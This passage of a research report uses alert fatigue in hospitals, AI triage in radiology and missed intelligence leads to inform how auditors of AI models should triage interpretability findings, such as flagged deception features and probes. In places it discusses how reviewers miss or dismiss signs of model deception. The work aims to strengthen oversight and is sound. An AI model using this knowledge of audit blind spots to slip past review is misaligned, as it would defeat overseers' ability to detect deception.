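Another approach is to keep the alerts but present them differently according to severity. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centres that used the same service to check for interactions. Only one of them varied the presentation by severity. Across 71,350 alerts, clinicians accepted 29% at that centre and 10% at the other.

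Clinicians accepted 100% of alerts for the most severe interactions at the hospital with severity levels, and 34% at the other. But the first hospital used a hard stop for these alerts, which means that the software did not allow the order to go ahead. The moderately severe alerts are better evidence, since clinicians at both hospitals could override them. They accepted 29% at the hospital with severity levels and 10% at the other. The hospitals may also have differed in other ways, such as how their staff prescribed or how well each had adjusted its software.

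Adding a severity label may not be enough without changing how the alert works. When van der Sijs added severity labels to the alert text at Erasmus MC, doctors were better informed but overrode more alerts. Some of those extra overrides may have been appropriate, because a label that correctly marks a warning as minor should make it easier to dismiss.

Hard stops change behaviour the most, but they have also delayed treatment. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, reported a randomised trial with nearly 2,000 clinicians on prescribing warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. One group met a "nearly hard stop", which they could override only with extra steps, usually a call to the pharmacy. The other group had the usual pharmacist intervention. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2% of alerts in the first group, compared with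 13.5% in the second.

The university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had their treatment delayed. The two groups had only 342 alerts in total, so there was more than one delay for every 100 alerts. The main measure also counted every abandoned order as a success, even if the patient needed it. Random assignment makes this the strongest evidence for any of the remedies, but it is only evidence that a hard stop prevents orders. A hospital would also need to know how many of those orders were mistakes.

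### Finding and retiring bad alerts

A few kinds of alert often account for a large share of alerts or overrides. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 different interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic from the first half of 2023. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode these eleven about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest. At the hospital with the 38,409 severe interaction alerts, one combination of two kinds of blood thinner caused 49.8% of them.

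At Mayo, a panel of more than 30 specialists looked for the reasons. The most frequent alert reminded doctors to verify the medicines a patient had been taking at home. It appeared 303,166 times, and staff took no action on 299,523 of them. Pharmacists shared this task, and the alert appeared if a doctor opened the record before the pharmacist had finished. Staff overrode eight of the eleven alerts at a steady rate, which the panel attributed to poor design in three cases, overlapping workflows in one and regulatory requirements in four. The four tied to regulation are hard to retire even if they don't help anyone.

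The other three alerts had increased suddenly. One told staff that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. The technical team found no fault in its logic, but overrides rose sharply in April 2023, around the time Mayo ended universal masking for COVID-19. The alert was also originally designed for infection-control administrators and was later changed to interrupt nurses and doctors. Checking the software alone would not have revealed a problem, because the change was in how the hospital worked.

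Replacing software can also undo years of improvement. Brigham and Women's Hospital had adjusted the alerts in its own record system to make them more accurate. It lost those adjustments when it moved to a commercial system in May 2015, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold.

In Vanderbilt University Medical Center's Clickbusters programme, clinicians and decision-support specialists put alerts through a ten-step review. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the programme reduced unnecessary alerts by 15%. The paper describes such manual review as labour-intensive and proposes using the comments that clinicians leave when they override an alert. In an earlier case, clinicians kept dismissing a suggestion to give insulin, commenting that the patient was already on it, and these comments led researchers to an error in the alert's logic.

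Vanderbilt collected 85,886 such comments in a year, too many for anyone to read routinely. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 and two physicians summarise 3,919 comments on eight alerts. Five experts, who did not know who had written each summary, rated GPT-4's summaries as more complete than the physicians' (3.4 compared with 2.7 out of 5) and about equally accurate. Liu and colleagues did not test whether using the summaries improved the alerts.

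Comments are only useful if clinicians write something specific. In the Boston intensive care units, the most common reason for overriding an interaction alert was "Will monitor", which doesn't show whether the alert was wrong or whether anyone monitored the patient.

Retiring an alert also requires agreement that doing so is safe. Van der Sijs asked doctors and hospital pharmacists whether the hospital could turn off 24 frequently overridden interaction alerts, and concluded that there were few opportunities to do so safely, partly because an alert that one specialist finds useless may help a doctor from another department.

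The people who manage alerts also have different incentives from those who receive them. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital, seven of whom helped to design or approve alerts. These seven said that people requested new alerts after safety incidents, and described a fear that regulators would penalise the hospital if someone missed a problem. One considered an alert very good if clinicians accepted it 20% of the time. Reviews of existing alerts had fallen behind for lack of time. A missed problem can be traced to a decision not to add an alert, whereas an added alert interrupts hundreds of people who had no part in the decision. The 15 clinicians in the study may have had stronger opinions than most, since only four of about 444 people responded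 to the first invitation.

As an inexpensive safeguard, the hospital usually runs a new alert silently for a few weeks before it goes live, so that its designers can see how often it would appear and for which patients.

Most of these remedies have been tried at only one institution. Bayview, Mayo and Vanderbilt each studied their own alerts, and Paterno and colleagues compared one hospital that used severity levels with one that didn't. Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, find the same weakness in research on newer AI-based systems and call for randomised trials at several sites that measure harm to patients. Acceptance rates are much easier to collect than data on harm, but a hospital can raise them by removing alerts that nobody accepts, even if this makes no patient safer.

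### What an audit can borrow

A 90% override rate in a hospital is a poor predictor of how auditors will behave, because alerts interrupt clinicians during other work, while reviewing findings is an auditor's job. Clinicians also know things about the patient that the software doesn't, which is why many of their overrides are right. An auditor who sees a feature labelled "deception" usually has no such extra knowledge, so a dismissal after one minute deserves less trust than a clinician's override.

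Learned distrust could be worse in an audit, because it doesn't depend on interruption. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, about one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. In the running example, one finding in 500 is important. At a minute each, a reviewer would screen for more than eight hours on average to find one. With the 95% filter the average falls to about 27 minutes, so the filter may help to keep reviewers attentive as well as saving their time. (How well people detect rare targets is a separate question, which the section on measuring missed findings takes up.)

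A shorter queue is more valuable to an audit than to a hospital. At Bayview, removing alerts didn't make clinicians more attentive to the rest, and removing findings may not make auditors more attentive either. But auditors spend all their review time on the queue, so every 1,000 findings removed frees nearly 17 hours.

The obvious first step is to have software group repeated findings so that reviewers screen each distinct finding once. If a quarter of the 10,000 findings were repeats, as with the reminders in New York, screening would take 125 hours instead of 167, which is still more than the audit has. The software should not delete the repeats, because features that look alike can differ in ways that matter, as the separate features for "state" and other "sta" words did. Repeats can also be evidence. If two tools that use different evidence make the same claim about a model, that is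 a reason to take the claim more seriously, whereas a hospital reminder that appears twice for one patient adds no information.

To help, severity levels would also have to change how findings are handled. Auditors could send the most serious kinds straight to a full check and batch minor ones for later. Just adding a coloured label to each finding in one long queue might do little. The next section examines whether ranking cases by severity improves results.

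The equivalent of a hard stop is a rule that a developer cannot release a model until someone has fully checked a particular finding. The audit's whole budget would cover only 50 such checks. The Pennsylvania trial suggests reserving the rule for a few kinds of finding and giving staff a quick way to appeal, because some stops will be mistaken.

Silent testing is easy to apply to interpretability findings. An auditor could run a new deception probe on old transcripts before sending its results to reviewers, and learn whether it would flag 50 of them or 5,000. Reviewers could also record a short reason for each dismissal. If they wrote "dialogue in a novel" 200 times, the probe is probably at fault, and someone should fix it before anyone reads more of its results.

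Retiring a detector because reviewers keep dismissing its findings is riskier in an audit than in a hospital. Suppose one probe produced 4,000 of an audit's 10,000 findings, and reviewers dismissed the first 50 they looked at. Fifty dismissals in a row would be a fair reason to suspect a hospital alert. In this audit, only 20 of the 10,000 findings are important, so even if the probe is as good as the other tools, a random 50 of its findings will usually contain nothing important. Removing it would then save 67 hours of review but discard eight of the 20 important findings. Dismissals can show that a detector is noisy, but an auditor has to test it on cases with known answers to learn whether it ever catches anything important.

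## Does ranking or splitting cases by risk improve results in medicine?

Removing a noisy detector can also discard important findings. Radiology departments often keep every case instead, and use a risk score to decide the order in which radiologists read the cases or how much reading each case gets. Reordering speeds up some results but doesn't change the amount of work. Reading some cases less can save work, but radiologists may miss more in those cases.

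### What reordering does to waiting times

Suppose one radiologist always takes urgent scans before ordinary ones but never stops partway through a scan. Let r₁ be the share of the radiologist's time that urgent scans demand, and r₂ the share that ordinary scans demand. W₀ is the average time a new arrival waits for the radiologist to finish the scan in hand, counting zero if the radiologist is free. If scans arrive at random, the average waits are

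urgent scans: W₀ / (1 − r₁)

ordinary scans: W₀ / [(1 − r₁)(1 − r₁ − r₂)]

When urgent scans are read first, an urgent scan waits only for the scan being read and any urgent scans ahead of it, while an ordinary scan waits for everything already in the queue plus any urgent scans that arrive before its turn.

Suppose a scan takes ten minutes to read on average. With the spread of reading times usually assumed in these models, W₀ is ten minutes multiplied by the share of time the radiologist is busy. If r₁ is 0.2 and r₂ is 0.6, the radiologist is busy 80% of the time and W₀ is 8 minutes. Urgent scans then wait 10 minutes on average and ordinary scans 50. Without priorities, the average wait for every scan would be 8 / (1 − 0.8), or 40 minutes. Priorities therefore shorten the wait for urgent scans by 30 minutes and lengthen it for ordinary scans by 10. The overall average is still 40 minutes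 because there are three ordinary scans for each urgent one.

The table keeps urgent scans at 20% of the radiologist's time and varies the rest.

| Total demand on the radiologist's time | Everyone's wait without priorities | Urgent scans | Ordinary scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 min | 6 min | 13 min |
| 80% | 40 min | 10 min | 50 min |
| 95% | 190 min | 12 min | 238 min |
| 100% | No limit | 13 min | No limit |

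Prioritizing scans makes little difference in a quiet department and a very large one in a busy department, but it doesn't add capacity. If seven scans arrive each hour and the radiologist can read six, the backlog grows by one scan an hour, and all of the scans in it are ordinary ones. The audit in the running example already has too little capacity. Screening everything takes 167 hours and only 100 are available, so the findings ranked last go unread.

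### Triage software in radiology

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears software that flags scans with signs of an urgent condition and moves them up the queue. In *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, FDA researchers Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024) predicted the time saved. They modelled one radiologist who takes ten minutes to read a scan and is busy 80% of the time, and a disease that affects 10% of patients. They assumed the software had 95% recall and an 11% false-alarm rate, the averages for 82 cleared products.

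Patients with the disease waited about 36 minutes less on average. In that model, the radiologist sets aside an unflagged scan as soon as a flagged one arrives. If the radiologist finishes the current scan first, the saving is about 29 minutes by the formulas above. The 5% of sick patients whom the software misses wait about 47 minutes instead of 40. Flagging more scans doesn't necessarily help, because more false alarms go to the front of the queue, and flagging every scan saves no time at all.

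In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) compared the model's predictions with records from an academic medical centre where the software was used to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. For patients who had one, the average time from scan to first report fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes during working hours. At nights and weekends it fell from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The model had predicted savings of 29.6 and 2.1 minutes, fairly close to the observed 22.2 and 2.8.

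That match is less impressive than it looks. The records did not show how many radiologists were on duty, so the researchers assumed three, although the department usually had three or four. With four, the model predicts almost no saving in working hours. The researchers also had to exclude about a third of the original scans because their timestamps put the finished report before the scan. Finally, they compared periods before and after the software arrived, so other changes in the department could have contributed.

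Still, the model may explain why earlier studies of such software disagreed. Reordering saves the most time when scans would otherwise wait for days. Some studies found no clear change for pulmonary embolism, and one found a saving of 12 minutes. In a study of clots found by chance on scans ordered for other reasons, the median time to a report fell from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148. But another study of chance findings found no significant change, so long waits may not fully explain the disagreement.

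Speeding up one urgent group can also delay another. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, simulated a department with software that flags two kinds of stroke but not a third, subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Patients with either of the first two waited less, but those with the third waited considerably longer because flagged scans were read before theirs. A study that measured only the two flagged conditions would have looked like a clear success. Mastrianni and colleagues had no hospital data to test this result, but it follows directly from how queues work. An audit that ranks findings by a list of known concerns would delay an unlisted concern in the same way.

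Order matters most when delay itself does harm. Thompson, Levine and colleagues cite evidence that about four in 100 stroke patients end up with less disability for every 15 minutes sooner that doctors treat them. An audit that reports only at the end gains much less from reading an important finding early, as long as someone reads it before the report.

### One reader or two

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, although more than 99% of the women have no cancer. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether an AI score could show which mammograms need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening.

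In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, a system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists looked at after reading the images without the marks. Radiologists always decided whether to call a woman back for more tests.

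The first 40,000 women in the AI group show how strongly the score concentrated the cancers:

| AI score | Women | Cancers found | Women read per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

About 85% of the detected cancers received a score of 10, as did about 7% of women with no detected cancer. That is not far from the hypothetical 95% filter in the running example, so a filter of roughly that quality is possible for some rare targets. But Transpara's developers had data from more than 200,000 examinations, including more than 10,000 biopsy-confirmed cancers. Nobody has a comparable collection of confirmed interpretability findings.

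*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) added the main result, the rate of interval cancers. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

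| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Recall (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI support did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. Interval cancers were also less common, but that could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% lower rate to an 18% higher one. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the trial shows that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

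The improvement in recall also needs careful interpretation. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard screening group. Adding the cancers found at screening gives totals of 420 and 355, although random assignment should have made the two groups similar. Chance may explain some of the 65 extra cancers, but most are probably cancers that standard screening would have missed and that would not have come to light during the follow-up. Finding them early could save lives, or it could lead to treatment for cancers that would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that the extra cancers were mainly small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, with no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers. This makes useful early detection more likely than unnecessary treatment for many of them.

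MASAI tested the scores, the marks and the single reading together, so it can't show that removing the second reader was harmless by itself. The marks may have helped the remaining reader find cancers that a second one would have caught. The researchers also wanted the scores to make radiologists more suspicious of high-risk images and less suspicious of low-risk ones. All the reading took place at one unit, with one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists, so other programmes might get different results.

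AI scores may also be best at recognising cancers that radiologists already find. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the version of Transpara in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% but left the second almost unchanged at 44.5%. Some interval cancers leave no visible sign on the earlier mammogram, so no score could catch them all. But anyone who tested the update only on cancers that radiologists had found would have overestimated how much it reduced misses, and anyone who tests a score only on METR's labelled transcripts risks the same mistake.

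### Two sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves survival. Many hospitals use software that scores patients continuously and alerts staff when the risk looks high. Studies of two such systems have left one with a good reputation and the other with a bad one.

Many US hospitals adopted a sepsis model built by Epic, a medical records software company. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it independently on 38,455 hospital stays. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises the results as 33% recall, a 17% false-alarm rate and 12% precision. Those rates imply that about 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The model would have flagged 22 of the 66 and raised about 159 false alarms. Flagging the same number of stays at random would have caught 12 sepsis cases.

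Even when the model caught a case of sepsis, its alert was not always useful. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's accuracy was 87% overall, but 63% using only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% using only data from before they ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent skill seems to have come from signs that clinicians were already acting on, and an alert is of little use if it mainly identifies patients whom staff are already treating.

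In November 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals train on their own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. In that study, the model scored between 0.82 and 0.92 at ranking patients with sepsis above those without, where 0.5 is chance. The first version had scored 0.63 in the study by Wong and colleagues. But precision was still low, as is usual for an uncommon condition, and staff continued to receive many alerts.

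The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins, has a better reputation. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied it at five hospitals, where 6,877 patients met the criteria for sepsis. After adjustment for differences between patients, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had a risk of dying in hospital 3.3 percentage points lower than those whose alert was not confirmed in that time (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1 points).

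This study cannot prove that quick responses saved lives, because clinicians chose which alerts to confirm. Suppose that 1,000 patients have obvious sepsis and a 10% risk of death, and another 1,000 have a confusing illness and a 20% risk. Clinicians quickly confirm 80% of the alerts for the obvious cases and 50% of the others. Suppose also that confirming an alert has no effect on survival. Of the 1,300 patients with quickly confirmed alerts, 180 die, or 13.8%. Of the 700 others, 120 die, or 17.1%. Mortality is 3.3 points lower in the first group only because more of its patients had obvious sepsis, which carried a lower risk of death.

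Adjustment can remove such a difference only if the records include what made some patients harder to diagnose. Clinicians may also have responded fastest to the sickest patients, in which case the true benefit would be larger than 3.3 points.

Assigning alerts at random avoids the problem. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial at one centre in Thailand that randomly assigned groups of patients to have the alert or not. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% without it. This is good evidence that the alert sped up treatment, but it does not show that more patients survived. Only three of the 11 studies in that review measured what happened to patients or their care, and the rest measured only the models' accuracy.

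The Epic and TREWS results don't show which model is more accurate, because the studies measured different things. Wong and colleagues measured how many sepsis cases the alerts caught. Adams and colleagues compared patients who had all triggered an alert, so the 3.3-point difference doesn't measure how many patients TREWS missed. The systems also differed in their training data, their definitions of sepsis and the support that hospitals gave them. TREWS's developers worked closely with nurses and intensive care doctors, which may have helped, but neither study measured that effect separately.

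### Should a person see the AI's answer?

In MASAI, a person read every case and saw the AI's score. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, argue for a different arrangement. In their experiment, radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI prediction, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI predictions did not consistently do so, even though having more information should help.

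Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although both were based partly on the same image.

Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of disease, or odds of 1 to 9. Taken alone, the radiologist's reading and the AI's result would each multiply the odds by four. If the two are independent evidence, the odds become 16 to 9, a 64% chance. If both are based on the same shadow in the image, the odds are only 4 to 9, a 31% chance. A radiologist who overlooks this overlap will be far too confident. Similarly, two AI filters with correlated errors can both flag the same false alarm, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

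Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person who sees the AI's prediction. For example, a hospital could let the AI decide the cases it is very confident about and send the rest to radiologists who don't see its answer. This saves reading time and keeps the radiologists' judgement independent, but it requires accurate confidence scores. If the AI gives 1,000 patients a 0.1% chance of disease and ten of them are ill, the hospital will send home ten sick people instead of the expected one.

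MASAI is a partial counterexample, since radiologists who saw the AI's output found more cancers. They looked at the images before seeing the AI's marks, which may have limited its influence, and they could learn from the results of further tests on women they had called back. But MASAI had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show which arrangement is better. Leaving women who scored 1 to 7 to the AI would have removed about two-thirds of the readings in the first 40,000 AI-group examinations, but it would have missed the six cancers that radiologists found among those women.

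How often people overrule an AI can also change without anyone deciding that it should. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used software to detect pulmonary embolism. They rejected 30% of its positive results at first and 12% by the second year. Either they had learned when to trust the software or they were checking it less carefully, and we can't tell which from agreement rates alone. Patient mortality did not change while each radiologist's monthly volume nearly doubled. That is somewhat reassuring, but mortality could easily stay the same even if radiologists missed a few more clots.

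### Medicine eventually learns who was ill

MASAI's researchers could check the score against evidence from outside the software. Biopsies showed which of the women called back had cancer, and follow-up identified interval cancers among those sent home. The researchers had also agreed they could stop the trial if the AI group's detection rate fell to three cancers per 1,000 women. If the cut-off for a second reader had been badly wrong, extra interval cancers would probably have appeared within a few years.

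Interpretability usually has no equivalent. If a reviewer wrongly dismisses a feature related to deception, people will discover the mistake only if the model later misbehaves, someone notices, and an investigation leads back to that feature. The closest thing to a biopsy is a full check, and the audit in the running example has only 50 of these for its 10,000 findings. Researchers do know the answers for models they have trained to misbehave, such as those in AuditBench, but these may be unusually easy to audit. An audit could copy MASAI's rule and give low-scoring findings less attention, but to learn whether the cut-off was in the wrong place, auditors would have to use some of their full checks on findings below it.

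## What have intelligence agencies learned about choosing which leads to follow?

An intelligence agency that drops a lead rarely finds out whether it was right, because most of the people it stops watching never do anything and no test, like a biopsy in medicine, can settle the question. Auditors have much the same problem. Agencies learn mainly from attacks, when an official inquiry examines the records to establish who knew what and how they used it.

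### Signals and noise

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the classic study of a missed warning, examines Japan's surprise attack on the US fleet in Hawaii in December 1941. Wohlstetter called clues to the enemy's next move signals, and the irrelevant or misleading material around them noise. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, so they had plenty of signals. In September 1941, for example, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where ships were moored in Pearl Harbor. But Tokyo also wanted reports on ships in other ports, and many other clues pointed to South-East Asia or the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter concluded that the United States had the relevant information, but also too much irrelevant information.

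Wohlstetter also recognised that a signal looks clear once everyone knows what happened next, which is the main difficulty with such studies. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect, now called hindsight bias, in 1975. People read about an obscure historical event, and those who were told the outcome rated it as more likely than the others did, even when asked to answer as if they didn't know it.

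When real threats are rare, even a strong clue is usually a false alarm, as with filters for rare findings. Suppose one person in 10,000 is planning an attack, and that 90% of attackers and 9% of everyone else visit a certain website. A visitor is about ten times as likely as the average person to be planning an attack, but the chance is still only about one in 1,000. After an attack, investigators can easily find out that the attacker visited the site, but counting the harmless visitors is much harder.

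### Fort Hood

On 5 November 2009, Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, shot dead 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. Long War Journal's *Report highlights emails from Fort Hood shooter to al Qaeda cleric* (2012) recounts that Hasan had begun emailing the cleric, Anwar al-Awlaki, in December 2008, when the FBI was already investigating Awlaki. The FBI later asked a commission led by its former director William Webster to review how it had handled the messages.

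Awlaki used more than 60 email accounts while under surveillance, according to Fox News' *New report on Fort Hood shooting to recommend changes at FBI*. One agent and one analyst in San Diego did most of the reading and had thousands of messages and other documents to review. The investigation was mainly about Awlaki. It served only as an occasional "trip wire" for finding other people of interest, according to a passage of the Webster report quoted in emptywheel's *The William Webster Report Working Thread* (2012).

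According to the Webster Commission's final report (2012), the trip wire alerted the FBI's San Diego office to Hasan's first messages. In January 2009, San Diego sent a lead to the FBI's Washington office, which covered the area where he worked. The lead was routine and had no formal deadline. Washington took about seven weeks to assign it to an investigator, who acted on it three months later. The investigator searched some databases, read Hasan's favourable Army records and decided not to interview him.

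Common Sense Wonder's *Internal Documents Reveal How the FBI Blew Fort Hood* (2013), a repost of a Mother Jones article, describes how an FBI investigator in San Diego asked the Washington office why its inquiry was so "slim" and said San Diego would at least have interviewed Hasan. The Washington investigator replied that the office didn't interview every Muslim who visited extremist websites, and that the subject was politically sensitive.

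That reply compared Hasan with the wrong group. Many people visit extremist websites, but very few serving Army officers write to a cleric whom the FBI is investigating for terrorism. An auditor could make the same mistake by dismissing a finding because "deception features are usually about fiction", even though the feature in question was active while the model was writing a report to its user.

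Hasan kept writing after San Diego sent the lead. The FBI's software did not link his new messages to it, and neither did the two readers. The Washington investigator never saw the later messages. San Diego thought the decision was Washington's, and Washington considered the matter closed, so nobody was responsible for looking at Hasan again.

After the Fort Hood shooting, the FBI improved its information technology, increased training, shared more with the Defense Department and gave headquarters a larger role in reviewing significant cases, according to a passage of the Webster report in US Deadly Events' *2009 — Nov 5, Violence, Mass Shooting, Army Major Hasan, Fort Hood, TX*. Headquarters review gives two offices a way to resolve a dispute. An audit should likewise give a third person the authority to decide when one reviewer flags a finding and another quickly dismisses it.

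### The Detroit airliner plot

On 25 December 2009, seven weeks after Fort Hood, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up a flight from Amsterdam as it approached Detroit, but the bomb did not explode. His father had already warned US officials in Nigeria about him. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) identifies 14 points of failure, most of which concern why nobody connected the father's warning with other reports.

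Officials at the US embassy in Abuja recommended placing Abdulmutallab on the No Fly List. But the rules required enough "derogatory information", and staff at CIA headquarters and the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) decided they had only enough to enter him in a general database. They did not believe the rules let them give extra weight to the embassy's report of its meeting with his father. The committee concluded that analysts had interpreted the standard too rigidly.

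A fixed standard is especially risky when the evidence is scattered. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a threat, and three offices each hold a report about the same person. Each report is 20 times more likely to exist if that person is a threat than if they are not. One report alone implies a 0.2% chance of a threat, so if the standard is 10%, all three offices will correctly decide that their report falls short. If the reports are independent, together they multiply the odds by 8,000 and imply a 44% chance. If two of them repeat the same source, the chance falls to about 4%. Analysts therefore have to combine the reports and check where each one came from.

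Several obstacles kept the reports on Abdulmutallab apart:

- The CIA did not circulate one key report until after the attack.
- A CIA counterterrorism office searched for his name too narrowly and missed the most important reports.
- An FBI analyst could not open relevant reports because of a wrong setting in her computer profile.
- The National Security Agency did not nominate people for the database if its reports only partly identified them.

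Congress had created the NCTC after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to bring all such reporting together. But the NCTC told the committee that "no one entity" was solely responsible for connecting the evidence. In additional views attached to the report, Senators Chambliss and Burr wrote that the NCTC's daily threat report covered only the most serious threats and that no single office there examined the rest. The committee also found that the NCTC's analysis directorate had too few staff.

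The NCTC preferred a team effort without fixed divisions of responsibility. Such overlap can help because a second agency may catch what the first one misses. Chambliss and Burr accept this, but point out that both the CIA and the NCTC had access to all the relevant reports and neither connected them. Analysts at both agencies were focused on attacks by al-Qaeda's Yemen branch within Yemen, not in the United States. They were therefore likely to miss the same case, as two AI filters would be if both were given the same misleading label.

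Officials disagreed about what had gone wrong. ASIS International's *9-11 Commission Co-Chairs* (2010) reports that the former chairs of the 9/11 Commission called it a failure of analysis, not of information sharing. The Director of National Intelligence took a similar view. The committee's list supports a broader explanation, because it includes analysts who failed to connect reports they had and others who never received them.

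An audit can split evidence among reviewers in the same way. One reviewer may have a feature with a slightly worrying description, another a transcript in which that feature is active, and a third a circuit that includes it. Each could reasonably dismiss their finding after a minute. Grouping findings by shared features and transcripts would let one person judge all three together. That person should be named so that everyone knows whose decision it is.

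### MI5 before the Manchester bombing

On 22 May 2017 Salman Abedi killed 22 people with a bomb at the Manchester Arena. MI5, the UK's domestic intelligence agency, had investigated him before. The barrister David Anderson assessed the internal reviews by MI5 and the police, and Sir John Saunders, a retired judge, later chaired a public inquiry.

At the time, MI5 was running about 500 investigations into Islamist terrorism and had about 3,000 active subjects of interest, meaning people it was investigating. It had closed its investigations of more than 20,000 others. Anderson (2017), in *Attacks in London and Manchester*, sets out the rule for ranking investigations:

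| Priority | What the investigation is about |
|---|---|
| 1 | Credible intelligence of attack planning that MI5 can act on |
| 2, high risk | Serious plans to fight abroad, large-scale fundraising or significant terrorist training |
| 2, medium risk | False documents or smaller-scale fundraising |
| 3 | Uncorroborated intelligence that needs more work to show whether there is a threat |
| 4 | People who were once a serious threat and might become one again |

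The ranking guides the allocation of staff but doesn't fix it. MI5 can suspend a lower-priority investigation when a more urgent one needs people.

MI5 opened a file on Abedi in 2014 because he might have been a man seen acting suspiciously with another subject. He wasn't, and MI5 closed the file that July. It reopened the file in October 2015 over his supposed contact with an Islamic State figure in Libya, but closed it the same day after learning the contact was indirect. Saunders (2023), in *Manchester Arena Inquiry Volume 3*, found the 2014 closure reasonable and thought the 2015 closure showed MI5 carefully checking its information.

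MI5 also had an automated process that searched its data for closed subjects who might have become active again. By 3 March 2017 it had flagged Abedi. The Independent reports that he was one of almost 700 closed subjects flagged. Staff scheduled a meeting for 31 May to discuss possible further steps, but the attack happened nine days before that date.

Saunders found no reason to believe that an earlier meeting would have prevented the bombing. The process used only information that MI5's investigators had already considered, and the meeting might not have led to any further investigation. Still, a correct flag is useful only once someone acts on it, and 89 days is a long time to wait for a first discussion.

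Flagging Abedi was fairly impressive, since a random pick of 700 out of 20,000 people would have had a 3.5% chance of including him. But this is a single case. Khalid Masood, who killed five people at Westminster two months earlier, was also a closed subject, and Anderson writes that MI5 had not detected his re-engagement in any way.

### The report that came too late

Saunders found that the main missed opportunity was in MI5's handling of two separate pieces of intelligence about Abedi, which it received in the months before the attack. Their contents are still secret. The same officer assessed both and thought the second might point to an urgent threat, but did not discuss it with colleagues straight away or write a report that day. Two other officers acted promptly once they received the report, which Saunders took as strong evidence that the first officer should have sent it sooner.

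Because of the delay, MI5 missed the chance to take an investigative step that Saunders considered justified. That step might have led MI5 to take Abedi's return from Libya on 18 May extremely seriously. Officers might then have followed him to the car where he kept the explosive, or police might have stopped him at the airport. Saunders found a real possibility of preventing the attack, but could not say that any of these events would probably have happened. MI5's review had judged that reopening the investigation would probably not have uncovered the plot. Anderson declined to take a view on that and stressed how uncertain any such judgement must be.

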